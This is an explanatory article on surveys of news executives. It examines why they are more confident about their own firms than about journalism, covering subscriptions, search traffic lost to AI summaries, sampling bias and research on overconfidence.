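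Newman found that many executives expected accurate reporting to become more valuable as cheap AI-made material and faked videos spread. A few publishers, mostly subscription businesses in Northern Europe and North America, said they were doing better than ever. Newman has some sympathy with the optimists, and argues in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* that technology platforms "do not hold all the cards" because good storytelling will be hard for AI to copy.

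For this to work, people have to notice that much of what they see is unreliable and then turn to professional journalists. The poll of American teenagers suggests that many wouldn't. Even those who would may read an AI summary of a newspaper's article without visiting the newspaper's site. Stevens and Minh are less exposed to this problem than most other respondents because their outlets don't depend mainly on advertisers or subscribers. The Australian government funds the ABC, and Nhan Dan is the official newspaper of Vietnam's ruling Communist Party.

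## Why executives were more confident about their own firms

Newman's main explanation for executives' confidence in their own firms is that some publishers have paying readers who don't arrive through Google. The Reuters Institute's summary says that upmarket subscription publishers with strong direct traffic (visits by readers who go straight to a publisher's site, app or newsletter) "can see a path to long-term profitability". Executives whose companies still depended on advertising and print worried about sharp falls in revenue.

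A year earlier, Newman and Cherubini found that many executives expected the chaos of a second Trump presidency to bring more visits, while others cited growing online subscriptions as a reason for confidence. Many of the 56% who were confident that year worked for richer subscription publishers in Northern Europe or the United States. The 2026 summary no longer mentions a boost from Trump.

### The executives' case

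In *Publishers focus on distinctiveness and trust*, Newman reports that Taneth Evans, head of digital at the Wall Street Journal, thought most publishers had recognised in 2025 the value of original work and "direct, meaningful relationships with our audiences". Outside the survey, New York Times chief executive Meredith Kopit Levien gave a similar reason for not worrying about Google's AI summaries. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Adds 230,000 Digital Subscribers in 2nd Quarter*, she said that years of building "direct relationships and daily habits" had made the company resilient.

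*World Press Trends Outlook 2025-2026* (Radcliffe, Nel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mood in a separate survey, with 63% of news executives optimistic about their company's next twelve months. WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, ran that survey in the summer of 2025 and received 172 complete replies from 66 countries. The published results put everyone in one of two groups, so people who would have answered "neutral" to the Reuters Institute may have had to choose one. The 63% therefore doesn't show that WAN-IFRA's executives were more hopeful than those the Reuters Institute surveyed.

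In *Confidence born of adaptation*, Henriksson (2026) asked François Nel, a contributor to the WAN-IFRA report, how executives could be so cheerful about a shrinking industry. Nel answered that many companies had become leaner and found new sources of income. Events, partnerships and other activities outside advertising and circulation brought in 25% of respondents' revenue in 2025, up from 13% in 2021. Nel also warned that the respondents were a self-selected group of managers who look for new ideas.

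The WAN-IFRA results also show grounds for hope beyond subscriptions. Publishers in developing countries expected advertising to be their largest source of income, yet they forecast revenue growth of 25%, against 8% in developed countries. Nel thinks this is because many of them avoided the heavy fixed costs of print and still have new audiences to reach on mobile phones. Newman's account best fits publishers in Northern Europe and North America, who made up much of the Reuters Institute's sample.

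### How the two kinds of publisher earn their money

A publisher funded by advertising earns a small amount each time someone opens a page, so its income rises and falls with the number of visits. A subscription publisher collects a regular fee from each subscriber, however they reach the site, and earns very little from a casual visitor who arrives from a search, reads one article and leaves. *Back to Basics*, a report by Piano, a company that sells subscription software, found that 60% of visitors in June 2025 came to a site once that month and looked at one page. These visitors brought in $0.23 of subscription revenue per thousand, compared with $25.52 per thousand for the most engaged readers, who came on at least four days.

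These readers were 8% of visitors, but multiplying each group's size by its revenue suggests that they supplied about half the money, while one-time visitors supplied about 4%. The revenue shares are approximate because Piano published medians, which don't add up exactly.

Subscription publishers therefore try to turn visitors into regular readers. The Media Leader reports that The Times of London encourages subscribers to download its app, switch on notifications and sign up for at least two newsletters. People who use the paper every day are less likely to cancel.

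But search still matters to these publishers. In Piano's data, 44% of the most engaged readers came through Google and 43% came directly, and Google search was the second-largest source of new subscriptions after direct visits. Some people who come through Google search for the newspaper by name and go to its homepage, so they are almost direct visitors. They were 7% of those who arrived from search but accounted for nearly 20% of the pages viewed. An AI summary is a poor substitute for the homepage they want, so these visits are probably less at risk.

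### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Two publishers each take in £100,000 a month, and each gets half its visits from search.

The advertising publisher has 5 million visits a month and earns £20 for every thousand. The subscription publisher has 9,000 subscribers who each pay £10 a month, which makes £90,000. It also earns £10,000 from advertising on 500,000 visits, at the same rate. Each month 300 subscribers cancel and 300 join, including 100 who found it through search.

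Both publishers then lose 40% of their search visits. The advertising publisher loses 1 million visits and £20,000 a month. The subscription publisher loses 100,000 visits and £2,000 of advertising revenue, but it also gains 40 fewer subscribers each month, so the shortfall grows over time.

| Monthly income | Advertising publisher | Subscription publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | £100,000 | £100,000 |
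| Immediately after | £80,000 | £98,000 |
| A year later | £80,000 | about £94,000 |
| In the long run | £80,000 | £86,000 |

After a year, the subscription publisher has about 8,600 subscribers. The number eventually settles at 7,800, when the one in thirty subscribers who cancel each month equal the 260 who join. If both companies started with a profit of 10% and couldn't cut their costs, the advertising publisher would make a loss at once. The subscription publisher would still be profitable after a year, but not in the long run.

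A subscription publisher with stronger direct traffic would get fewer of its visits and new subscribers from search, so all its losses would be smaller. The length of the forecast also matters. The survey question covers only one year, when the subscription publisher in the example loses less than half of what it will eventually lose.

Most real publishers earn money from both subscriptions and advertising. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 76% of respondents named subscription or membership as an important source of revenue and 68% named display advertising, so at least 44% must have named both.

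### Whether subscription publishers were really protected

Early data from Piano's clients support the executives' case. Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, the median number of visitors fell by almost 2% while revenue rose by 10%. Of the publishers that lost traffic, 70% still increased their revenue. But part of the growth came from higher prices, which publishers can't keep raising indefinitely without losing subscribers, and the number of active subscriptions was close to levelling off.

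Later figures from the same company, Piano, are less comforting. *The great traffic reckoning* reports that search traffic fell 36% across hundreds of sites, while revenue fell 16% and total audience fell 9%. Piano presents the fall in revenue as small, but it was larger than the fall in audience, which would be unexpected if the lost visitors had mostly brought in little revenue. Piano doesn't say what the revenue figure includes. If it covers only new subscriptions, it leaves out renewals, which are the steadiest part of a subscription publisher's income.

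A publisher's exposure to AI summaries also depends on what it writes about. Enders Analysis, a research firm, found that a third of search keywords for the Sun and the Mirror, two popular tabloids, triggered an AI summary in 2025. For the Telegraph, a subscription newspaper, the figure was 16%, according to Campaign Asia's *The weather is changing*. Enders expected the commercial effect to be "modest" at first and then to grow.

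Some executives may have been confident because the damage hadn't reached their own firms. In WAN-IFRA's survey, 41% said their search traffic had risen over the past year, while 37% said it had fallen. Total readership was also steadier than search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, a normal change after an election year.

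### What publishers planned to produce

Confident executives had a plan as well as a business model. Most of those surveyed believed that publishers would succeed by being more distinctive, even if that meant losing some readers. They intended to do more of what is hard for AI to copy and less of what it can produce cheaply.

| Type of work | Net score |
|---|---|
| Original investigations and on-the-ground reporting | +91 |
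| Contextual analysis and explanation | +82 |
| Video | +79 |
| Human stories | +72 |
| Audio, such as podcasts | +71 |
| Evergreen content (articles that don't date) | −32 |
| General news | −38 |
| Service journalism | −42 |

Newman said on the Reuters Institute's podcast that an AI system can't report from the scene, but it has the data to answer questions about the weather or travel. Martin Schori, head of AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, wants journalism that can't be reduced to "three bullet points". Executives also thought video and audio would be harder to summarise than text, and advertisers were spending more on sponsored short videos.

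The plan suits a subscription publisher well. Service articles mainly attract one-time visitors from search, who rarely subscribe, so the publisher loses little revenue by cutting them. An advertising publisher earns money from those visits and would have to replace it. Investigations are also expensive, and a publisher without subscribers may struggle to earn back what it spends on them.

YouTube was the platform on which publishers most wanted to spend more effort, with a net score of +74. Google owns YouTube, so publishers that replace search visits with YouTube viewers will still depend on the same company.

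Nearly all the executives planned more original reporting, so that plan can't explain why some were confident about their own firms and others weren't. A net score of +91 means that at least 91% planned it. Since only 53% were confident about their firm, more than a third of respondents must have planned more original reporting without being confident.

### Money from AI companies

A few executives expected AI companies to become important customers. OpenAI had signed agreements with the Guardian, the Nordic group Schibsted and Axios, among others, and Amazon had signed with the New York Times, Condé Nast and Hearst. In some of these agreements the companies pay to use articles, while others involve a share of revenue or more prominent links. The terms are mostly secret.

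Among publishers, 20% expected substantial licensing income, 49% expected a minor amount and 20% expected none. Those who expected substantial income came mainly from upmarket news companies. Those who expected none were mostly local publishers, public broadcasters and companies in smaller countries, and Newman said many of them didn't think they would be included in negotiations.

Optimists argue that people will judge chatbots by their accuracy, so AI companies will keep paying for reliable, up-to-date facts. Sceptics expect AI companies to let their licensing agreements lapse. Either way, expected licensing income explains little of the executives' confidence. Even if everyone who expected substantial income was confident, about a third of all respondents were confident without expecting it.

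### The hope that readers will return

Just over half of respondents (52%) believed that a flood of unreliable AI content would send people back to trusted news. Newman said some of this may be wishful thinking. He also said on the podcast that publishers are in an awkward position because they warn the public about AI's mistakes while using it to cut their own costs.

If readers did return, most serious news organisations would benefit, so the belief that they will is as much a reason for confidence in journalism as in one's own firm. It can explain the gap in confidence only for executives who expected their own company to gain more than others. A well-known newspaper with an app on millions of phones might reasonably expect that, but a small site that people know only from search results could publish equally accurate work and gain nothing.

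### The survey's evidence against this confidence

About 148 respondents were confident about their own firm, but only "a small number" of publishers reported doing better than ever. Many of the confident respondents were presumably expecting an acceptable year rather than a record one.

Lack of resources was a barrier to innovation for 62% of respondents. Newman said on the podcast that companies put nearly all their money and attention into what they already do. About half the executives also complained that rival departments were working toward different goals, and others had trouble finding people with technical skills. The 62% and the 53% who were confident about their company add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were in both groups.

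Publishers that hope to pay for investigations by automating routine work had not yet saved much money through AI either. Of the leaders surveyed, 44% called the results of their newsroom AI projects promising and 42% called them limited. Two-thirds (67%) had cut no jobs because of AI, 16% had cut staff slightly and 9% had added roles or costs.

Subscriptions are also becoming harder to grow. Newman expects broadcasters such as CNN and Sky to compete for the same subscribers. Nel estimates that only about one person in ten worldwide pays for news, and argues that there isn't enough reader revenue to fund every publisher, just as there was never enough advertising.

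The confident executives may still have been right about 2026, since a company can have a good year while neglecting new products and making little progress with AI. The evidence gives more reason to doubt the "path to long-term profitability", because a publisher that can't innovate will eventually need something to replace the subscribers it loses.

### The firms that were not confident

Newman doesn't break down own-firm confidence by type of company, so the evidence about less confident firms comes from his descriptions and other data. He points to publishers that depend on advertising, which lose money when they lose visits, and to those that depend on print.

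Print still supplied 44% of revenue at the companies in WAN-IFRA's survey, more than digital sales and advertising combined. Radcliffe and colleagues reproduce estimates by the consultancy PwC that daily newspapers worldwide lost about $2.8 billion in print revenue in 2025 and gained about $1.0 billion in digital revenue, enough to offset 38% of the loss.

Small publishers were also in a weak position. Axios found that their search traffic had fallen most steeply. Fewer readers know them by name, and most of the big AI licensing deals have gone to larger companies.

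Newman thinks large Northern European groups with several titles are in a strong position, but that a local website or a lone creator can also do well by keeping costs low and serving a particular interest. He worries most about the companies in between, which don't have "anything truly distinctive" or a plan for the future.

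## The explanation that stronger firms answered two different questions

In January 2020 Newman suggested that the gap came partly from a growing divide between publishers, as Flueckiger reported in *Publishers confident about their own prospects, but less certain about journalism's future* (2020). Quality titles were moving to subscriptions or membership, while the rest struggled with broken advertising models, indifferent readers and too little investment in digital products. If the survey mainly reached the quality titles, its respondents could be right both to trust their own companies' prospects and to worry about everyone else's. They may also have been judging different things, since a company's prospects, unlike journalism's, are mainly commercial.

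### How accurate answers can produce a gap

Suppose an industry has 100 firms of equal size. Next year 30 will grow and 70 will shrink by similar amounts, so the industry will shrink. A researcher hears from 50 of the firms, 26 of which will grow, and every respondent forecasts correctly. Then 52% are confident in their own firm, yet all 50 expect the industry to shrink.

But a representative sample could also produce the same 52% if some executives were mistaken. A representative sample of 50 would contain 15 growing firms and 35 shrinking ones. If 11 executives at the shrinking firms wrongly expected growth, 26 people would again be confident.

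| | Skewed sample, no mistakes | Even sample, 11 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that will grow | 26 | 15 |
| Firms that will shrink | 24 | 35 |
| Executives confident in own firm | 26 (52%) | 26 (52%) |
| Executives who are wrong | 0 | 11 |

The skew in this example is large, because growing firms were about two and a half times as likely to take part as shrinking ones. A much smaller skew may be enough to produce the survey's real figure of 53%. If 40% of all news companies had good prospects, those companies would have to be 1.7 times as likely to take part as the others. If half had good prospects, they would only have to be 1.13 times as likely.

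Nobody in the example is confident about the industry, whereas 38% of the survey's respondents were confident about journalism. However, the respondents worked in 51 countries, and in its 2022 edition the Reuters Institute found less confidence in journalism where politics was polarised, the economy was weak or journalists were under attack. Executives in different countries could therefore disagree about journalism and all be right.

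### Whether the survey reached the stronger firms

The best evidence of a skew also comes from the 2022 edition. Newman warned that many publishers "not represented in our survey" still relied on declining revenue from print and even broadcasting. He called the outlook "extremely challenging" for those without a clear digital plan.

Most respondents said their own company's revenue had grown over the previous year. Over roughly the same period, daily newspapers' worldwide revenue from advertising and circulation fell almost 3%, from $86.2 billion to $83.8 billion, according to PwC estimates that Radcliffe and colleagues reproduce. The executives were reporting what had already happened, so optimism about the future can't explain the difference. But the comparison is loose, because the survey also covered broadcasters and online companies, and PwC's figures leave out income from sources such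 as events and licensing.

The way the Reuters Institute chooses respondents probably favours stronger companies. The Institute invites executives responsible for digital or wider strategy, and a struggling local paper may not have anyone in such a post. In 2020 it noted that many of the publishers in its survey had received money from Google's innovation funds. Publishers that win grants for digital projects are likely to be further ahead than those that don't apply.

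WAN-IFRA's respondents, whom François Nel described as self-selected, also seem to be doing better than the industry. Tobitt (2026), *Global news industry revenue level in 2025 as publishers diversify beyond print*, reports that 41% of them had increased their staff over the past year and about 30% had cut it. Press Gazette counted more than 3,000 job cuts in Britain and the United States during 2025, but half of WAN-IFRA's respondents worked in developing countries, so the survey and the count of job cuts largely cover different places.

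Their revenue forecasts are harder to interpret. In 2024 WAN-IFRA's respondents expected their revenue to grow by an average of 10.6% over the next year. The association estimates that newspaper revenue worldwide was flat in 2025, at $125.7 billion. The respondents may have worked for unusually successful companies, or they may have been too optimistic. The average may also give a small publisher as much weight as a large one, and some of the expected growth may have been inflation.

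### How unevenly the growth is spread

A skewed sample is most misleading when a few companies take most of the growth. For example, the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, runs a revenue index with the consultancy Deloitte that covered 13 publishers, nine serving consumers and four serving businesses. Their combined digital revenue rose by 3.9% from a year earlier in the last quarter of 2025, but digital revenue fell at seven of the publishers, according to AOP's *Digital publisher revenues up by 3.88% YoY in Q4 2025* (2026).

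The Media Leader's *'Uneven' growth as digital revenues increase 5.1%* adds that revenue grew by more than 25% at about a third of the 13 companies, which must mean four. Subscription revenue rose by 24%, while display advertising fell slightly. Strong brands that relied mainly on subscriptions generally did better than mid-sized publishers that relied on advertising.

If executives at all 13 companies had described that quarter accurately, fewer than half would have reported growth, but all could have said the group was growing. This is the opposite of the Reuters Institute's result. Uneven growth therefore produces the survey's gap only if successful companies are more likely to take part or the industry as a whole is doing badly.

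Subscription income in particular seems to go mainly to a few big national and international brands, in what the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2021* (2021) describes as a "winner takes most" market. At the time, The Washington Post was planning to add 150 jobs and take its newsroom above 1,000 people, while many medium-sized and local publishers had very few staff left.

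The New York Times had 7.6 million digital subscriptions by the 2022 edition, about a tenth of the 72.6 million paid digital subscriptions that WAN-IFRA estimates worldwide for 2025, though some of its subscribers were paying for crosswords or recipes. The leading publishers may also be growing faster than the rest. Radcliffe and colleagues cite growth of 13% at the 50 leading publishers with paywalls, against 8% for paid digital circulation worldwide. If the two figures are comparable, subscriptions at the remaining publishers grew by less than 8%.

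These figures count subscriptions rather than income, so they give only a rough idea of how concentrated income is. Some small publishers have done well too. South Africa's Daily Maverick gets 40% of its revenue from members, and the editor of Zetland, a Danish site, said in late 2019 that it was balancing its budget for the first time. A sample of stronger firms could therefore include many small ones.

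The 2025 edition of the survey quotes José Antonio Navas, head of subscriptions at Spain's El Confidencial, who thought AI platforms were widening the inequality between large and small publishers. An executive at a large publisher could agree and still expect a good year.

### What "journalism's prospects" can include

An executive can answer the question about a company's business prospects from its budgets, subscriptions and advertising bookings. Journalism's prospects can also include press freedom, political influence and whether anyone reports on local councils and courts. A company can prosper while all of these get worse.

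In the 2020 edition, for example, Jeremy Gilbert, then director of strategic initiatives at the Washington Post, was worried about local newspapers with heavy debts, falling advertising and slow progress online. These were commercial problems, but at other companies. Executives in that survey were less confident about public-interest journalism in particular than about their own firms.

Success with subscriptions can make executives worry about journalism. In the 2022 survey, 47% feared that subscriptions were pushing journalism towards richer, better-educated readers and leaving others behind. An executive with that worry might see a rise in subscriptions as good for the company but bad for the public.

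The return of Donald Trump could also affect the two answers in opposite ways. In the 2025 edition, Newman and Cherubini wrote that uncertain times "tend to be good for business", but the executives they surveyed were worried about attacks on the press and about governments or their allies gaining control of news companies.

Journalism's prospects also depend on public trust, which a subscription publisher can partly do without. *'Unsettled Time'* (2026), a Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) article on the Digital News Report, states that fewer than four in ten people trust the news they see. Subscribers are a minority of the public, so a publisher could keep them while trust fell among everyone else.

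The different meanings of the two questions help explain why the answers moved differently after 2022. Media leaders' confidence in their own firms fell sharply in the 2023 edition, when publishers were worried about declining traffic and advertising (Poynter, 2023), and then partly recovered. WAN-IFRA's survey shows a similar recovery. According to Bizcommunity's *Publishers remain resilient despite rising costs and geopolitical uncertainty*, 55% of its respondents were optimistic about the next 12 months, a year after most had been pessimistic. The figure was 61% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Political attacks and declining trust didn't ease in the same way, and confidence in journalism kept falling.

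But politics and business aren't completely separate. Phil Chetwynd, global news director of the French news agency AFP, said in the 2025 edition that populist and authoritarian pressure was affecting "both our journalism and our business", because AFP depends on the health of the news companies that buy its work. The difference in wording also doesn't explain the early results well, since the gap was widest in 2020, before the company question included the word "business".

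### Other surveys of publishers

Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing, has asked publishers about their own companies and about "the media industry". The second question is more commercial than the Reuters Institute's question about journalism. If the gap came mainly from the broad meaning of "journalism", it should be smaller in Digiday's results.

Digiday's *Publishers' feelings about the media industry are shaky* (2025) reports that 60% of publishing professionals agreed that they were optimistic about their company's prospects for 2025, while 28% said the same about the industry. This 32-point gap is about twice the Reuters Institute's. Another 41% disagreed that they were optimistic about the industry, which leaves 31% who did neither.

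Most of the optimism about companies was mild, with 48% agreeing somewhat and 12% strongly. Three years earlier, Digiday (2022) found that more than 40% were strongly optimistic about their company, compared with roughly 20% for the industry. The gap between company and industry optimism therefore appears in both a more confident year and a less confident one, although the figures may not be directly comparable.

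Digiday's surveys are weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. *Publishers show optimism for their own companies in 2024* (America's Newspapers, 2024) reports that the late-2023 survey covered only 54 people. "Publisher professionals" may also include people who aren't leaders, and "the media industry" can cover television and entertainment as well as news. Still, Digiday found a wide gap even though both of its questions were largely commercial, so the Reuters Institute's wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap in its own survey.

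WAN-IFRA asked respondents only about their own companies, so its survey can't show a gap between their views of their companies and of journalism. Tobitt suggests that the different question may explain why WAN-IFRA's 63% was so much higher than the Reuters Institute's 38% for journalism. The Institute's 53% for companies is a fairer comparison, and it leaves a difference of 10 points. WAN-IFRA also offered no neutral answer, which could explain that whole difference if about one in five of the Institute's other 47% would have chosen "optimistic" when given only two options.

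The two samples also differ. Just over half of WAN-IFRA's respondents were chief executives, publishers or managing directors, while 23% of the Reuters Institute's were chief executives or managing directors. Only 2% of WAN-IFRA's respondents worked for state-owned media. WAN-IFRA also ran its survey several months earlier.

WAN-IFRA's results do support the idea that business and press freedom can move in different directions. In the same survey, 45.5% of respondents said media freedom had worsened in their country over the past year, and only 10.6% said it had improved. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% were optimistic about their company but said media freedom had worsened, and the true share was probably higher.

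Even WAN-IFRA's own summary refers to "confidence in the future of the industry", although the question was about the respondent's company.

### What a breakdown by type of firm would show

Newman's published results don't show whether the confident executives worked for the stronger companies. The only breakdown by type of employer is for 2020, when confidence in their own company was at least 27 points lower among respondents from public broadcasters than among the other respondents. Many public broadcasters were facing budget cuts.

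One would expect this if executives judge their own companies realistically. But this single comparison is from six years earlier and doesn't separate subscription publishers from those that rely on advertising or print. Breaking down the 2026 results that way would be a better test. If confidence was high at subscription publishers and low at the others, the skewed sample would explain the 53% well. If executives at declining print companies were almost as confident as those at successful subscription newspapers, at least some of them were probably too hopeful.

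## The explanation that leaders overrate their own firms

Executives may also rate their own companies higher relative to others than the facts warrant, an error researchers call overplacement. The columnist in The Irish Times came close to suggesting this by remarking that, according to "evolutionary theory", leaders who expect to fail rarely last. The remark is half a joke, but it could describe several processes, not all of which involve a mistake.

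### What the remark could mean

Optimists may be more likely than pessimists to become leaders and to stay in the job. Someone who thinks a newspaper is doomed probably won't apply to run it, and a board is unlikely to appoint a candidate who says so. The people who answer the survey would then be more hopeful about their companies than others with the same information. But pessimists who are right also drop out of the survey, because their companies close. The remaining leaders may be hopeful because their companies are in better shape.

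Optimism may also help leaders succeed, which would make it partly self-fulfilling. A confident chief executive may work longer hours, keep going after setbacks and compete for business that a more cautious one would leave to others.

Or leaders may feel obliged to sound hopeful whatever they privately think. Staff, lenders and advertisers may abandon a company if its chief executive voices doubts about its future, whereas nobody has to sound hopeful about journalism as a whole. This pressure should be weaker in the Reuters Institute's survey than in a speech to shareholders, because Newman publishes only totals for the confidence questions. Still, leaders who are used to sounding hopeful may do so in a questionnaire out of habit.

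These processes could all raise own-firm confidence every year, but they can't explain why it changes from one year to the next. It dropped 31 points in the 2023 edition, and neither media leaders' personalities nor their duty to sound optimistic can have changed that much in twelve months.

### How new business owners rated their chances

The best-known evidence that people in business overrate their own firms comes from *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988). In spring 1985, the researchers surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm. The typical owner had been in business for a year and worked at least 60 hours a week. Owners rated the odds that their own business would succeed, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

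| | Own business | Similar businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds of success | 8.1 out of 10 | 5.9 out of 10 |
| Rated at 7 out of 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Rated at 10 out of 10 | 33% | 11% |

Among the owners, 68% gave their own business better odds than similar ones, 27% gave the same odds and 5% gave worse. Earlier studies suggested that between half and 71% of firms close or change hands within five years, so even the odds they gave similar businesses were optimistic.

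Cooper and colleagues also checked whether owners with better prospects were more optimistic. They used nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, management experience and starting capital. Together these explained only about 1% of the variation in owners' ratings of their own odds, with badly prepared owners as hopeful as well-prepared ones.

The public broadcasters' low confidence in 2020 suggests that media executives pay more attention to their circumstances than the owners in the 1985 survey did. Executives also have years of accounts to go by, while nearly half of those owners ran new or newly bought shops.

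One of Cooper and colleagues' explanations could still apply to publishers. People tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call post-decisional bolstering. The Reuters Institute runs its survey in November and December, when many executives have probably just settled their plans for the coming year. They may be most hopeful about those plans before anyone has tried them.

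For the 1985 results, Cooper and colleagues published how many owners gave each pair of answers, which Newman did not do for the Institute's survey. If 7 out of 10 or better counts as "confident", 38% of owners were confident about both their own business and similar ones, 43% only about their own, 2% only about similar ones and 17% about neither.

Among owners who were confident about similar businesses, 23 were confident about their own for every one who wasn't. Among the other owners, the ratio was 2.5 to one, roughly a ninth as high. If the two kinds of confidence were as closely linked among the 280 media executives, about 21% of them, or 60 people, were confident about their own firm but not about journalism. This is only an illustration, since American shopkeepers in 1985 may be a poor guide to news executives. The possible range for this share is 15% to 53%, so the estimate is close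 to the bottom.

### Forgetting how good the competition is

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, studied a more specific mistake. In their experiments, players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The best-ranked entrants filled those places and shared $50, and each remaining entrant lost $10. If nine players entered a market with room for four, they would make nothing in total, because the five losses of $10 would cancel out the $50.

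The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on the players' skill at puzzles or trivia in others. More players entered when skill decided, which suggests that they expected to outrank the others. This difference was largest in groups that had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. Many of these players expected entrants as a whole to lose money but expected to make money themselves, much like an executive who is worried about journalism but confident about their own company.

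These players seem to have forgotten that their rivals had also volunteered because they thought they were good, according to *Overconfidence*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics. Camerer and Lovallo call this "reference group neglect".

Publishers could easily make the same mistake with their plans for more original reporting. An executive who considers only the quality of the company's own journalists will overestimate what the plan can achieve, because rivals are also improving their reporting and hope to sell it to the same small group of people who pay for news.

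But the mistake depends on how hard the competition looks. *Overconfidence* also describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which too many people entered markets that seemed easy and too few entered markets that seemed difficult. People underrated themselves in the difficult markets, apparently because they thought about their own problems and forgot that their rivals had the same ones.

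Few executives would have called publishing an easy business in late 2025, so if Moore and colleagues' result applies to media leaders, they should have underrated their own firms relative to others. The result therefore gives little reason to expect the 15-point gap in the opposite direction in 2026. It fits the 2023 edition better, in which leaders' confidence in their own firms may have fallen below their confidence in journalism.

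### When overconfidence pays

A mathematical model gives some support to the columnist's appeal to evolution. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) describes two rivals who can each claim a prize worth *r*. If only one claims it, that rival gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one wins the prize. If neither claims it, neither gets anything.

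Each rival makes a claim only if it believes it is the stronger. It may misjudge the other's strength by an amount *ε* in either direction, and it adds a bias *k* to its own strength. A rival with a *k* of zero sees itself accurately, and one with a positive *k* is overconfident. Its average gain is

*p*(win) × (*r* − *c*) − *p*(lose) × *c* + *p*(unopposed) × *r*,

where each *p* is the chance of that outcome. Strategies with higher gains spread, either because their users survive or because others copy them.

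Johnson and Fowler found that when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of fighting for it (*r*/*c* > 3/2), the only stable outcome is a population in which everyone is overconfident, with *k* equal to *ε*. In a more realistic version, where the misjudgements vary in size, the threshold is only about 0.7, so overconfidence can spread even when the prize is worth somewhat less than the fight costs.

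An invented example shows how a false belief can be profitable. Suppose a publisher is slightly weaker than its rival, and both are considering a new market worth £3 million, where a fight would cost each of them £1 million. A realistic publisher would stay out and earn nothing, while an overconfident one would enter. It would lose £1 million if the rival also entered, but gain £3 million if the rival overestimated it and stayed away. On average, it would profit if the rival stayed away more than a quarter of the time. If the market were worth only £500,000, the rival would have to stay away more than two-thirds of the time.

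Confidence helps in this model only because overconfident rivals take part in more contests. It doesn't make them stronger, and it doesn't work as a bluff because their opponents can't see it. This benefit is narrower than the harder work or higher morale that Cooper and colleagues thought might also help optimistic owners.

The columnist's claim also conflicts with the model when the prize is small. If *r*/*c* is below 1/3 in the simple version, a population in which everyone underrates their own strength is stable, and an overconfident newcomer does worse. Leaders who doubt their chances would then outlast the hopeful ones. Publishers fighting over a shrinking number of advertisers or print readers may be in this position, while those competing for a large new group of subscribers may not. Johnson and Fowler had no data on companies, so their model can show that overconfidence may survive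 in business, but not that media executives are overconfident.

The model predicts a larger bias when rivals know less about each other's strength, and Johnson and Fowler expect overconfidence to be especially common with new technologies. AI made the future of news much harder to predict between 2022 and 2026, yet leaders' confidence in their own firms fell by 22 points over the same period. The figures don't support the model, but they are only weak evidence against it, because worse business conditions could have hidden a growing bias.

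### How most people can reasonably think they are above average

The main objection to research on overplacement comes from *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011), which argues that a majority of people can rate themselves above average without any of them reasoning badly. An earlier version, *Overconfidence?* (2007), illustrates this with drivers who can judge their skill only by whether they have had an accident. The table applies Benoît and Dubra's figures to 15 drivers.

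| Skill | Chance of an accident | Drivers | Had no accident | Had an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium | 2/5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Low | 4/5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 2/5 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Nine drivers have had no accident, and five of them are highly skilled, so a driver with a clean record has a 5 in 9 chance of being in the top third. That driver's estimated risk of an accident is 2/9, or 22%, compared with 40% for drivers in general. All nine should conclude that they are better than average, so 60% of the drivers do, and each has used the evidence correctly.

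The same reasoning can produce a confidence gap even in a representative survey. Suppose 100 publishers know that only 40 of them will have a good year. Fifty have had an encouraging autumn, and 30 of these will have a good year, as will 10 of the other 50. Executives at the 50 encouraged firms each have a 60% chance of a good year, so they are right to be confident. Half the industry is then confident about its own prospects, although everyone knows that most publishers will have a bad year. Twenty of the confident executives will be disappointed through bad luck, even though they judged their chances correctly.

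Overplacement can explain the gap even if every publisher replies, unlike the explanation that the survey reached mainly stronger firms. Finding a few confident executives whose companies later did badly would not prove overplacement.

However, people can't all be estimating their odds correctly if their average estimate is better than the true average for the group. In the drivers' example, the nine estimates of 22% and the six higher ones average 40%, which is the true risk. The 68% of business owners who thought they had better odds than similar firms could therefore have been reasonable, but an average of 8.1 for their own firms against 5.9 for similar ones is much harder to defend. That gap would be justified only if the businesses surveyed were unusually promising. The sample may have leaned somewhat that way, since firms that failed within months could not take part.

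The Reuters Institute's figures can't be used for this stricter test, because 53% and 38% are shares of respondents who chose a particular answer, not average estimates.

Later work found that some overplacement is real. Benoit, Dubra and Moore, in *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, designed two experiments to get around the objection. Participants took easy quizzes and, as a group, rated themselves higher than people who reasoned correctly and cared only about money could have. Since the quizzes were easy, the result doesn't settle how executives judge themselves in a difficult industry.

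### How editors rated their climate coverage

The 2022 edition of the Reuters Institute's survey found a similar gap in views of climate change coverage, a subject that has little to do with profits. Of the 246 news leaders asked, 65% rated their own organisation's coverage as good, but only 34% said the same of news coverage in general, and 29% called general coverage poor. This 31-point gap was about twice the gap between leaders' confidence in their own firms and their confidence in journalism in the same survey.

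This comparison is cleaner than the one about prospects because both answers are about the quality of the same kind of reporting. The newsrooms had also already published the work in question, so neither uncertainty about the future nor hope for a new plan can explain the difference.

A sample of better-than-average newsrooms could still explain why leaders trust their own firms more than journalism as a whole. Respondents named the cost of travel and a lack of money for specialist journalists among the main obstacles to good climate coverage. Large, prosperous organisations can afford both, and they were probably more likely to be in the survey. Their leaders could be right that their own coverage was good and that most of what the public saw elsewhere was not.

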